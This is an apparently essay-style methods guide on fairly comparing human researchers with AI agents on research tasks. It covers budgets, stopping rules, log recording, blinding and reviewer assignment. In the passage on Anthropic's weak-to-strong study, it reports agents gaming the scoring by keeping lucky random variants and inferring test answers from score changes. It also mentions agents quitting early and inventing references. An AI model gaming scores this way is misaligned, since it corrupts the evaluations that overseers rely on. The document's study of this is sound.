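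In two of the studies, the human researchers had limited help from AI. Jaffe and Sherburn had AI write the experts' code but did not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Chen and colleagues let researchers use AI assistants to search for papers and help write up an idea, as long as the idea was their own.

The running example follows Jaffe and Sherburn's rule because it keeps AI out of the decisions that reviewers will grade. People may ask the coding agent to train a model on the filtered documents, but not whether the result is convincing or what to try next. The organizers can check the recorded exchanges with the coding agent, but they can't stop someone from consulting a chatbot on their phone. They should therefore ask everyone afterwards whether they did, promise that an honest answer won't affect their pay, and report how many people broke the rule.

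### When the work stops

Agents often stop before they have to. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, each of the two runs used less than half of its budget for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. In one run, the agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never revised its solution approach after that, although it had 110 hours left.

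Agents differ in how early they stop. On the short tasks in *1GC-7RC* (2026), which allowed 40 to 120 minutes each, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 used about half of the allowed time on average, while the other agents typically used all of it. The paper suggests that Codex was saving tokens, the units of text that models process. The leaderboard of another benchmark, PostTrainBench, notes that someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

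Prompting the agent to continue, or forbidding it to stop, makes sense when the aim is to find the best result it can reach. Jaffe and Sherburn required both people and models to use the whole GPU budget. In a study of research judgment, however, reviewers should also grade the decision to stop. An agent that quits after a rejection has made a poor decision, and reviewers wouldn't see it if the organizers had reminded the agent to continue.

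The running example therefore lets both sides stop at any time before the deadline, without prompting them to continue. If a crash or failed connection interrupts the agent, the organizers restart it, because it didn't decide to stop. Human participants paid by the hour have a reason to fill the time, while those paid a fixed fee have a reason to finish early. A fixed fee with a bonus for highly graded logs would reduce both problems.

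### Four ways to match budgets

Each person in the running example works 40 hours over a 104-hour period, from Monday at 9 a.m. to Friday at 5 p.m. To convert this into a budget for the agent, we assume that the person costs $150 an hour, as in Chen and colleagues' study, and that one agent's model calls cost $10 an hour. Both arms also get 40 hours on one GPU, which the table leaves out because it costs the same for each.

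| Rule | Person's budget | Agent's budget | Cost of the agent's model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same elapsed time | 104 hours, 40 of them working | 104 hours without a break | $1,040 |
| Same working hours | 40 hours | 40 hours | $400 |
| Same money | $6,000 | 600 hours | $6,000 |
| Until each side judges itself done | No fixed amount, up to a generous limit | No fixed amount, up to the same limit | Unknown in advance |

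Giving the human and the agent the same elapsed time shows which does better work by a given deadline. This favors the agent, which can work overnight. The advantage is smaller when experiments are slow, because a person can start a training run in the evening and read the result in the morning.

An hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of human time. In *RE-Bench*, agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the human experts. Matching working hours therefore favors agents when many quick attempts are enough, and people when progress depends on using a long period well.

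Giving humans and agents the same amount of money usually gives agents far more hours to work, though how many more depends on the price. Chen and colleagues report about $4 an hour for an agent's model calls, so $6,000 would buy 1,500 hours. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report about $22 an hour including compute, so the same amount would buy about 270 hours. If prices fall, the same agent will get more hours without having become a better researcher. Even so, money is the natural measure for someone deciding whether to hire a researcher or pay for an agent.

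Letting each side decide when to stop favors whichever side keeps working for as long as the work is improving, and puts agents that quit early at a disadvantage. This is appropriate if stopping is part of what the study measures, but it makes differences in quality harder to explain, since one log may be better only because more work went into it.

A budget stated in hours is ambiguous when agents run in parallel. "Forty hours" could mean one agent working for 40 hours, ten agents working for 4 hours each, or ten agents working for 40 hours each, which is 400 agent-hours. One agent working for 40 hours can learn from each experiment before planning the next, while ten agents working for 4 hours each can try more ideas at once but have fewer chances to build on what they find. Human hours can also be unclear. METR found its time records unreliable for programmers who ran several agents at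 once, because they often did unrelated work while waiting. A study should report both the elapsed time and the total hours across all agents or people.

Matching budgets exactly matters most when more resources would improve the work a lot. METR (2026) describes each person or agent by a curve of score against spending. If the curves are nearly flat beyond a reasonable budget, reporting the score is enough. If they are still rising steeply, the study should compare several budgets, because results at only one are incomplete.

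METR (2026) also proposed an "expenditure horizon" to summarize an agent's ability on an optimization problem. The Decoder describes it as a way to calculate when agents become more expensive than people. METR tested agents on NanoGPT, a public effort to train a small language model faster. Those agents, which did not include the newest models, had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort.

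In the running example, the organizers give both sides a 104-hour deadline and 40 GPU-hours per question. The GPU limit matters most, because a researcher who can do only a few training runs has to choose them carefully. An agent with an almost unlimited number of experiments could get a good result by trying everything. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the volume of agents' ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste.

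This choice still gives the agent more time to think, and its working hours and speed may reveal that it isn't a person. The organizers could instead limit the agent to 40 hours, but it would probably still read and write much more than the person. They should report the agent's costs and hours so readers can see how another rule would change the comparison.

### How budgets shaped three results

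In *RE-Bench*, whether human experts or AI agents scored higher depended on the time allowed. Wijk and colleagues compared 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts on seven tasks with attempts by agents running OpenAI's o1-preview or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a total of 2 hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 8 hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

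The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts. With eight-hour attempts, the human result is the best of four people's scores, so it doesn't show what one person would achieve in 32 hours. The agents probably led early because they worked faster. Most of their solutions were no better than the reference solution, but they produced so many that a few were very good.

These models are now two years old, so the results are weak evidence of who would win today. Newer models also seem to make better use of long budgets. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after the first 30 of 40 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. But if a study tests only one budget, such as 2 hours or 32, the winner could still be different at another.

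Anthropic published two larger comparisons in 2026. In one, by Wen and colleagues, the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method closed, from 0 if the strong model did no better than the weak one to 1 if it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

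In August 2026, Chen and colleagues compared people and agents at reducing ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception. The 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of these problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and could see the score of each method before proposing the next. On all seven problems, the agents beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

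How the human and agent budgets compare depends heavily on the measure. The table's estimates assume that the two researchers in the weak-to-strong study worked eight hours a day, and that people cost $150 an hour in both studies. The figures for the August study are averages per problem and assume that everyone used all the time allowed.

| Measure | Weak-to-strong: people | Weak-to-strong: agents | August study: people | August study: agents |
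|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 days | 5 days | 8 working hours | 48 hours |
| Total hours | 112 | 800 | 34 | 240 |
| Cost | $16,800 plus computing | $18,000 including computing | $5,100 plus computing | $960 plus computing |
| Scores seen while working | Number not reported | Unlimited | None | About 150 |

In the weak-to-strong study, the humans and agents cost roughly the same, but the agents had about seven times as many total hours. The agents also had seven times as many hours in the August study, but the humans probably cost more.

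The budgets also leave out some of the most important differences. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents had the researchers' implementations of the existing methods, and Anthropic's graph of the agents' progress starts at the human result. The researchers also gave each agent a different direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents still reached almost three times the human score, so the directions explain only part of the gap. The people also had a narrower job, since they tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones.

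The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked. Wen and colleagues found that some exploited this by keeping the luckiest of many random variants or by working out test answers from changes in the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The best method also worked on new math and coding problems, scoring 0.94 and 0.47 respectively, which suggests that its gains were real. But one of the agents' top methods produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

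In the August study, the main difference between the agents and the human researchers was feedback. An agent could find out why its first method failed and try again, but researchers couldn't revise a promising idea that failed because of one bad setting. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. Some of the human ideas for those problems might have worked after an hour of adjustments.

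Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, and note that the best of about 150 noisy scores tends to be too high. A fairer test of initial ideas would compare the human ideas with the first method each agent proposed. A fairer test of whole projects would let people see their scores and revise their methods, as the agents could.

Both studies are good evidence that agents can make rapid progress when a program can score each attempt. They give much less evidence about research judgment, because the agents had far more chances to correct a bad choice than the people did.

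### What to report about both arms

Many studies don't give readers enough information to notice such differences. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 human baselines in evaluations of AI models. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI. They recommend how to design, run and report baselines, and all three stages matter for a study of research logs.

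*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, requires a study to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. The study should also report their results, describe the resources they had, and explain any differences between the human test and the AI test.

Research projects that last for days need more detail, because the two sides can use their time and computing in such different ways. A study of research logs should report at least the following for each arm:

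| What to report | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Number, qualifications, recruitment and dropouts | Model, version, harness and reasoning setting |
| Selection of logs | Number of attempts per question and any logs left out | Number of runs per question and any logs left out |
| Incentives and instructions | Pay, bonuses and the exact task text | The exact task text and all other instructions |
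| Prior knowledge | Experience with the topic and time spent preparing | Checks for known answers and any literature supplied |
| Tools | Hardware, software, data and internet access | The same, plus any refusals |
| Outside help | Which uses of AI the rules allowed and how the organizers checked | Suggestions from people and use of other models or agents |
| Budget allowed and used | Working hours, elapsed time, GPU-hours and cost | Total agent-hours, elapsed time, GPU-hours and cost |
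| Feedback | Number of scores seen before the final version | Number of scores seen before the final version |
| Stopping | Who or what ended each project, and when | The same, plus any restarts or prompts to continue |

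## Recording the work and hiding who did it

Agents leave much fuller records than people, even with the same task and comparable budgets. A person may think about a strange result for an hour and write one line about it, or nothing. If reviewers received these records unchanged, they would recognize the author immediately and know much more about the agent's reasons than the person's. The organizers therefore have to record people more fully than usual and then remove the signs of who did the work.

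*Scientist World* (2026), a set of research environments for agents, shows how much of a record an agent leaves. The average attempt lasted 5.4 hours and included 25 experiments, 3.7 revisions of the idea and 6 revisions of the method. The team kept the full turn-by-turn record, a log of each experiment, and an average of 35 commits (saved versions of the work).

Agents' logs can still have gaps. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) removed the summaries of the models' reasoning from its released logs. Since missing reasons can lower a log's grade, the organizers should run a short trial to check that the harness saves the agent's reasons as well as its actions.

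### Ways to record a person's research

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, recommend recording the steps of a project and the reasons for them while the work is under way. Interviewing people afterward is easiest, but they argue that it works badly because papers rarely give the order of events, only the researchers know the reasons for each step, and people have limited access to their own past reasoning. An organizer can check the order against code versions and experiment logs, but no similar record exists for the reasons.

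The organizers can do this in several ways:

| Method | What it records well | What it misses | How it may change the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and command capture | Commands, file changes and web pages | Reasons, and any thinking away from the computer | People may avoid attempts that could look foolish |
| Commits | Changes to code and experiments, in order | Reasons, and attempts the researcher never saved | Very little, if people save their work as usual |
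| Lab notebook | Results that seemed important, with some reasons | Whatever seemed too obvious or too minor to write down | Little, for people who already keep one |
| Spoken thoughts | Doubts and half-formed ideas | Thoughts that are hard to put into words | Talking may slow people down or distract them |
| Prompted decision notes | The evidence and reasons behind each main decision | Decisions that don't trigger a prompt | Having to give a reason may improve the decision |

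Commits are useful records because people already make them as they work. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs human projects from commits and reports that they reveal intermediate decisions missing from the final papers. But a commit may show only when a researcher dropped a method, and reviewers would also want to know whether the researcher had a good reason.

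Screen capture, by contrast, records too much. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) divided streams of people's mouse and keyboard actions into meaningful stretches and labeled each with its goal. It did the same for agents, which made human and agent work comparable. But the labels are partly guesses, because someone scrolling through training documents may be checking for near-duplicates or just looking around.

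Recording spoken thoughts also produces a lot of material. A person who talks for four hours of a 40-hour week, at 150 words a minute, produces 36,000 words to transcribe and shorten. The hesitations and changes of direction would make it obvious that a person was speaking.

Prompted notes are probably the best main record for a study of research judgment, with commits and captured commands used to check them. In the running example, the researcher fills in a short form before each training run, after each result, and at the end of each work session. They write what they did, what they expect or conclude, and what they will do next. A person who writes 25 notes at three minutes each spends 75 minutes on them, or about 3% of the 40 hours.

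Nobody should be able to edit a note later. Otherwise a researcher could change Monday's prediction after seeing Tuesday's result, perhaps without meaning to deceive. Shi and colleagues guard against this in agents' logs by tracing each statement to the step where it first appeared. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) could add to its records but not rewrite them, and it had to save each plan before running the experiments that used it. It also marked whether each claim was exploratory. The running example applies these rules to both arms, so a researcher who notices a mistake adds a correction below the original note.

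The agent fills in the same form as the human researchers, at the same points. If the humans alone had to state what they expected from each experiment, doing so might improve their decisions and give them an advantage. Even when both use the form, the study measures researchers who stop to explain themselves, and they may make better decisions than usual. The form's wording should at least be neutral, because a question like "Is it time to change course?" would alert researchers to a decision they might otherwise have missed.

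People may also work differently because someone is recording them. They may repeat an experiment they would normally trust, or skip a quick, untidy test that would have saved a day. The running example has only 12 people, which is too few to measure this effect. The organizers can reduce it by giving people a practice day with the recording software and promising that reviewers will never see the raw recordings.

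### One text interface for both sides

Some clues about who did the work never arise if people and agents use the same text interface. The best precedent is a medical trial that compared 20 primary care physicians with AMIE, Google's AI system for medical consultations (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*).

Actors played patients in 159 scenarios. Each simulated patient had two typed consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order. The organizers didn't tell the actors which was which and instructed both AMIE and the physicians not to reveal whether they were human. AMIE and the physicians then completed the same questionnaire about their diagnosis and recommended treatment.

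Three specialists, from a pool of 33, graded each pair of consultations. They had the full transcripts and questionnaires, and they read the two consultations in random order without knowing who had conducted which. They rated AMIE significantly better on 30 of 32 measures.

The trial is a useful model for grading research logs because the specialists saw how each side gathered evidence as well as what it concluded. Tu and colleagues also used the full transcripts to examine where AMIE's advantage came from. They had AMIE diagnose patients from the physicians' conversations, and an automated evaluator rated these diagnoses about as accurate as those from AMIE's own conversations, and both sets as more accurate than the physicians' diagnoses. This suggests that the physicians asked good enough questions but interpreted the answers less well than AMIE did.

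The shared interface did not remove every clue to authorship. AMIE's replies were more structured and significantly longer than the physicians'. The questionnaire allowed 3 to 10 possible diagnoses, and AMIE always listed 10, while the physicians averaged 5.36. A specialist who noticed either pattern could have guessed the author. A form for research logs should therefore ask for a fixed number of items, such as the two most likely explanations of a result.

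The interface may also have put the physicians at a disadvantage. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that physicians don't normally hold consultations by live text chat, although those in the trial had two practice sessions. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, give some idea of the cost. In their pilot, physicians and a later version of AMIE handled the same 20 scenarios by text, voice and video:

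| Average score | Text | Voice | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| AMIE | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |

In the pilot, AMIE led by 16.8 points in text and 10.8 points in video, so the text interface may have exaggerated its advantage. This evidence is weak because the pilot was small and a language model did the scoring. In the main study, where human evaluators graded 100 video consultations by each side, AMIE still led by 83% to 68%, so the interface can't explain the whole gap.

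Video made blinding much harder, though. Nagda and colleagues asked the physicians to turn their cameras off because AMIE had no face, but AMIE's synthetic voice was still recognizable. The physicians worked more naturally than in the text trial, but the evaluators had a better chance of telling them from AMIE.

In machine learning, the closest equivalent to the text chat is Jaffe and Sherburn's shared coding agent. Researchers who already use coding agents would probably be hindered less by it than the physicians were by text chat, though some would still miss working directly in the code. In the running example, the organizers make the AI agent use the same coding agent as the people. The people and the AI agent still write their own instructions and notes, so the organizers also have to convert the logs.

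### Converting the logs into a common record

*TraceML* (2026) shows that a single format can hold both human and AI work. It contains 4,465 human trajectories from 134 competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and runs by two agents on seven of those competitions. Its purpose is to compare how people and agents work, so the author doesn't need to be hidden.

Li and Chen offer a format that fits research decisions more closely. It divides a project into eight kinds of entry: research questions, idea updates, insights, challenges, literature searches, literature, plans for code and experiments, and results. Links between entries show which evidence led to which change and why. The format has no field for recording whether a person or an agent produced an entry.

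The running example uses a simpler version in which each entry covers one experiment or one decision. Each entry lists the stage of the project, the action, the result, the interpretation, and the next step with the reason for it. If the researcher gave no reason, the organizer writes "none recorded," because supplying a plausible one would add to the work that reviewers are supposed to grade.

The organizers convert each log in six steps:

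1. **List what has to survive.** Before anyone rewrites the log, an organizer lists every experiment, result, decision and stated reason in it.
2. **Remove names and tool signatures.** These include usernames, file paths, token counts and the harness's automatic messages. Even the layout can identify a tool, since the two agent systems in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* record their logs in different formats. The names of models that the researcher tested have to stay.
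3. **Replace timestamps.** Each entry gets a number, the GPU-hours used so far, and the quarter of the 104-hour period in which it falls. A quarter lasts 26 hours and always includes one night, so reviewers can't see who worked through the night. They can still see roughly how much time was left when someone gave up on an approach.
4. **Cut to a comparable length.** The organizers limit the number of words per entry, not the number of entries. They remove repeated output and progress messages but keep every failed experiment.
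5. **Normalize the style.** A language model rewrites every log according to the same instructions.
6. **Check the result.** A second person compares the rewritten log with the original and with the list from step 1, restores anything missing, and deletes anything the model added.

Shortening the logs also makes the reviewers' job easier. *Atlas* (2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use coding agents for complex research tasks. Several said they needed 30 minutes to 3 hours to make sense of a run, and those runs had typically lasted 30 minutes to 8 hours. They were reading their own agents' work on their own projects, so a reviewer with an uncut log of a stranger's five-day project would probably need longer.

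A program can do part of the final check. Shi and colleagues also convert different agents' logs into one format, and their software rejects any quotation that doesn't exactly match the original log. The organizers could use similar software to confirm that every number in a rewritten entry appears in the raw one. But only a careful reader will notice a change in certainty, such as "this might be noise" becoming "this is noise."

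The organizers should report how many errors the second person found in each arm. Suppose the lists contain 300 items per arm, and the rewriting lost 24 from the human logs and 3 from the AI logs. The second person can restore those items, but the difference suggests that the rewriting method suits agents' writing better. The method may also have damaged the human logs in ways that nobody noticed.

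### Whether style normalization works for long logs

The main evidence for style normalization comes from Si and colleagues' study of proposals. They worried that people might write in a more engaging and informal tone, or signal quality by including more examples and details. They therefore told a language model to edit the wording and formatting of every proposal to match a template, while preserving the exact meaning and keeping every section, example and data source.

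The first author then checked that each rewritten human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, experts tried to tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart and were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Because the test was small, their true success rate is uncertain. If they had made 20 judgments and got 10 right, for example, it could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

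There seems to be no similar test on whole research logs, and the method will probably hide the author less well in them. A proposal contains one plan, and Si and colleagues' writers all followed the same seven-part outline from the start, whereas a log contains dozens of entries from different stages of a project. A reviewer who sees forty tidy lists of next steps in a row may suspect an agent, even though a single list would reveal almost nothing about who wrote it.

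Checking a log also takes much longer. If each of the 24 logs in the running example has 40 entries, the second person has to compare 960 entries with the originals, which takes 48 hours at three minutes each. The second person has to check the AI logs as carefully as the human ones, because a rewrite can also hide an agent's mistake or make its reasoning clearer than it was.

Some of the instructions that suited proposals would make a log inaccurate. Si and colleagues told the model to replace any version of Claude or Llama in a proposal with the latest version, and to delete numbered citations. Changing the model version does little harm to a plan that nobody has carried out, but in a log it would misstate which model the researcher tested.

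A rewriting model might also correct errors that reviewers should see. If a researcher wrote that a difference of 0.1 points "proves" the hypothesis, the model might change the word to "suggests," which sounds more scholarly. The reviewer would then judge the researcher to be more careful than they were. The model's instructions should explicitly require it to keep mistakes, overconfident claims and contradictions.

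Rewritten logs may all sound as if an AI wrote them, even when a human did the research. The organizers should tell reviewers at the start that software has edited every log, so they don't take the style as a clue to the author.

### The same failed experiment, before and after conversion

Suppose that a person and an agent in the running example both test whether removing near-duplicate documents reduces word-for-word repetition. Each trains one small model on all the documents and another on a filtered set. The filter turns out to have removed almost nothing, so the experiment fails to test the idea. The person writes:

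> Tues 11:40pm. ugh. filtered run basically same as baseline, 2.0 vs 2.1. was about to call the idea dead but the filter only dropped 0.3% of docs?? threshold way too strict. rerun at .8 tmrw, not burning gpu on a 2nd seed til thats done

The agent's entry reads:

> Wed 03:12:07. run_014 complete (exit code 0). Results summary: baseline repetition 2.10%, filtered 2.00%. Checked filter_stats.json: 312 of 104,000 documents removed (0.30%). The similarity threshold (0.95) is likely too strict, so this run does not test the hypothesis. Next steps: (1) queue runs at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70; (2) compare repetition rates; (3) update notes.md.

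After conversion, the entries look like this, although a reviewer would see only one of them at a time:

| Field | Person's entry | Agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Second quarter; 9 of 40 GPU-hours used | Second quarter; 15 of 40 GPU-hours used |
| Action | Trained one model on all documents and one on filtered documents, with a similarity threshold of 0.95. | Trained one model on all documents and one on filtered documents, with a similarity threshold of 0.95. |
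| Result | Repetition was 2.1% with all documents and 2.0% after filtering. The filter removed 0.3% of documents. | Repetition was 2.1% with all documents and 2.0% after filtering. The filter removed 0.3% of documents. |
| Interpretation | The researcher was about to reject the idea, then noticed how little the filter had removed. The threshold was much too strict. | The threshold was probably too strict, so the experiment does not test the hypothesis. |
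| Next step and reason | Repeat with a threshold of 0.8. Wait for the result before using GPU time on a second random seed. | Repeat with thresholds of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then compare the repetition rates. |

The clock times, typing errors, file names and numbered list are gone. The person's note didn't give the original threshold, so the organizer took it from the recorded command. Both entries give numbers to the same precision, because agents often report more decimal places than people do.

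The person's near-mistake has to stay in the record. A rewriting model might shorten the interpretation to "The threshold was too strict," which would make the two entries almost identical, but reviewers would no longer know that the person nearly rejected the idea because of a bad test and avoided doing so by checking the filter. If they knew this, some would mark the person down for the hasty first reaction and others would give credit for the check.

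The next steps also differ, because the person plans one new run and the agent plans three. One run uses less of the GPU budget, while three could show whether repetition falls steadily as the filter removes more documents. The difference may help a grader guess the author, but the organizers can't remove it without changing what the researchers decided.

### What the organizers cannot hide

Working habits can identify an author even when the writing style does not. Shi and colleagues measured six habits of agents, including whether they investigate several subjects at once and whether they persist with an idea after a bad result. For every habit, the choice of model explained more of the variation between runs than the task did (median 43% versus 7%). They compared models only with each other, but a reviewer who knows how current agents behave might also be able to tell an agent's log from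 a person's.

*TraceML* compares people with agents directly and reports consistent differences in how they explore ideas, check results, switch between models and combine models' predictions. They also differ in how often they keep making small changes to the same solution. The data come from competition entries, so these differences may be larger or smaller in open-ended research.

Four features of a log are especially hard to hide because reviewers need them to judge the research:

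| Feature | How it may reveal the author | Why reviewers need it | What the organizers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experiments | Agents can prepare and launch experiments much faster than people. | To see how well the researcher used the budget, and how many attempts came before a reported success | Give both sides the same GPU limit |
| Parallel work | An agent can follow several lines of work at once more easily than a person can. | To see whether later experiments used what earlier ones had shown | Give each side one GPU |
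| Typical errors | An invented reference suggests an agent, and a forgotten file suggests a person. | The errors are part of what reviewers grade. | Correct only spelling and grammar |
| Persistence | An agent may stop unusually early, or make small changes for days. | To judge the decision to stop or change course | Show only roughly how much time had passed |

It is better to prevent a difference between the human and AI logs during the research than to hide it later. In the running example, each side has one GPU, so neither can run many experiments at once, and the organizers don't have to disguise that kind of parallel work. The agent can still queue experiments overnight, so its log will probably contain more of them.

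Organizers can sometimes summarize a habit instead of showing it in full. If an agent tries 20 slightly different settings, 20 separate entries would make the log look mechanical. The organizers can instead write one entry stating that the researcher tried 20 settings and giving the best, worst and typical results, so reviewers still learn that the best result may be partly due to luck.

For any other clue, the organizers can consider whether a reviewer who didn't care about the author would still want the information. Such a reviewer wouldn't need the exact time of a command, but would want to know that a researcher ignored three failed replications, even if one group, people or agents, makes that mistake more often than the other.

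If the organizers are unsure whether a cut removes too much, they can test it on a few trial logs. Two experienced researchers grade the full versions and two others grade the shortened ones. If the second pair misses a serious mistake that the first pair found, the cut removed too much. A test this small would detect only large losses of information.

When in doubt, organizers should usually keep the evidence and accept weaker blinding, because the authorship guesses will show how weak the blinding was. But if the conversion removes a bad decision, reviewers can't grade it and the scores won't show the omission.

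Stronger blinding makes more sense when the study has a narrower question. A study of single decisions, for example, can leave out the number of experiments and the researcher's persistence. In the running example, the organizers need whole logs, so they keep all four features in the table. They list these remaining clues to authorship before scoring begins, and publish the original and converted versions of several entries so readers can judge how much the conversion hid and whether it removed anything important.

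## Assigning logs to reviewers, scoring them and choosing the sample size

In the running example, the organizers now have 24 converted logs and 16 reviewers. Experts often disagree about the same piece of research, so the organizers have to assign the logs so that these disagreements don't favor one arm. Before anyone starts reading, they also need to work out how large a gap between people and agents the study could detect.

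### Dealing out the logs

Each reviewer reads six logs on six different questions, three by humans and three by agents, and never both logs on one question. The organizers can produce such an assignment in four steps:

1. Shuffle the 12 questions and split them into two sets of six.
2. Give each set to two reviewers. One reads the human logs on three of the questions and the AI logs on the other three. The partner reads the opposite log on every question.
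3. Put each set in a random order, which both partners follow.
4. Repeat with a new shuffle and four new reviewers until all 16 have their logs.

One shuffle might produce this:

| Reviewer | Reads the human logs on questions | Reads the AI logs on questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 9 | 3, 8, 12 |
| B (A's partner) | 3, 8, 12 | 2, 5, 9 |
| C | 1, 6, 10 | 4, 7, 11 |
| D (C's partner) | 4, 7, 11 | 1, 6, 10 |

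Every shuffle adds one review to each of the 24 logs, so four shuffles give each log its four reviews. If a reviewer proposed one of their assigned questions, or knows the person who worked on it, the organizers shuffle again.

This balance cancels out differences in how harshly reviewers score. Each arm gets 48 reviews, three from each reviewer. If one reviewer scores everything a point lower than the others do, both arms' averages fall by 3 ÷ 48, or about 0.06 points, and the difference between them stays the same. The shared order also cancels out the effect of tiredness, because whenever one partner reads a human log last, the other reads an AI log last.

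If just four reviewers wrote all 96 reviews, each person's tastes would have much more influence on the result. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated studies of automatic summaries, keeping the number of documents and judgments the same. Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, dropped sharply when only a few people did all the judging.

### Comparing two logs side by side

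A reviewer could instead read both logs on one question and decide which shows better judgment. Research on translation suggests this would give more reliable results. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 translation ratings from professional translators. They used samples of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies and measured how often a repeat study would confirm the differences found in the first.

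The results were most stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a given text. For English–German translation, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without restrictions. The running example is closer to another arrangement that was tested, in which each rater gets equal numbers of translations from every system but the texts can differ. That also improved stability a lot, though generally less. This balance removes the effect of a reviewer who is harsh about everything, but not of one who finds a particular question trivial and marks down whichever log on it they read.

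In the running example, reviewers don't read logs side by side, despite this extra noise, because doing so would weaken the blinding. If one log on near-duplicate documents has 9 experiments and the other has 40, a reviewer could guess from the difference which one is the agent's. A reviewer who expects one human log and one AI log can also identify both authors by recognizing one.

The first log would also affect how the reviewer judges the second. A reviewer who has just read that an overly strict threshold ruined the filter will find the same mistake obvious in the next log, and may judge it more harshly than they would have before reading the first.

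*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a platform for comparing AI agents that search the web and write reports. Users see the steps and final reports of two anonymous agents side by side, then vote for one report, a tie or "both are bad." They can also vote on individual steps. In a trial with 17 annotators and 176 queries, the agent that ranked first on its reports had the lowest share of positive votes on its steps, 75% compared with about 90% for the other two. The paper attributes this to the agent's vague, loosely ordered messages about its work. Reviewers therefore still need a common record when they read logs side by side.

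A vote also doesn't record how much better one log is. With only 12 questions, one arm would have to win at least 10 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Side-by-side review makes more sense for comparing two agents, since reviewers then have no human author to look for.

### The scoring sheet

Reviewers in the running example score each main decision from 1 to 10 as they reach it in the log. The average of these scores is the reviewer's score for the log. Reviewers also score the whole project at the end, but the organizers treat that score as secondary because of the hindsight problem.

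The scoring sheet should define each score without mentioning who might have done the work. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic study of how well AI models judge research proposals, AI safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5. An overall score of 1 meant that a proposal was comparable to the output of a typical language model, and a 5 meant that it was comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher. These definitions did little harm in that study because a model had written all the proposals. In a blinded comparison of people and agents, they would encourage reviewers to guess the author first and then choose the score.

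The running example describes decisions instead. A score of 2 means the researcher accepted or rejected an idea on evidence that couldn't settle it. A 5 means the choice was reasonable but the researcher missed an obvious check, and a 9 means the researcher picked the test within the budget that was most likely to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

Reviewers also use the sheet to give a reason for each score and state their confidence. Before opening a log, they write a few lines about how they would approach the question. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* used a similar exercise, in which raters suggested a correct method for reproducing the result. Writing a plan first makes reviewers think about the question before one researcher's approach influences them, though it may also make them prefer logs that resemble their plan.

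### What to tell reviewers about the mix

Reviewers should know that the logs include work by both people and AI agents, and that software has edited all of them. The organizers shouldn't say how many of each kind a reviewer will get. Someone who knew that three of their six logs were by agents could work out the last few authors by elimination.

Another option is not to mention AI at all. In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the selection round for an AI safety fellowship, alongside proposals by professional researchers. The selectors didn't know that any were AI-written, and nobody noticed. One came last, and the other ranked 37th out of 74. Baig and colleagues had picked the two from 40, reformatted them and made small changes to the style, so this isn't a clean test of what a model can do. But it suggests that reviewers with no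 reason to suspect AI authorship may miss it in a short proposal.

That approach would be riskier in the running example, where half the logs are by agents and each is much longer than a proposal. Some reviewers would become suspicious partway through, and the organizers wouldn't know which ones were grading under that suspicion. Telling everyone the same thing at the start avoids this, but it makes all of them think about authorship.

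The organizers should publish the exact wording of these instructions with the assignment. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked by hand how 284 papers reported human evaluations of long texts. Many of the papers left out important details, such as who made the judgments and exactly what they measured.

### Logs with planted mistakes

Similar scores for people and agents could mean that their judgment was equally good, or that the reviewers couldn't tell good judgment from bad. To find out which is more likely, the organizers can give reviewers a few logs that contain known mistakes.

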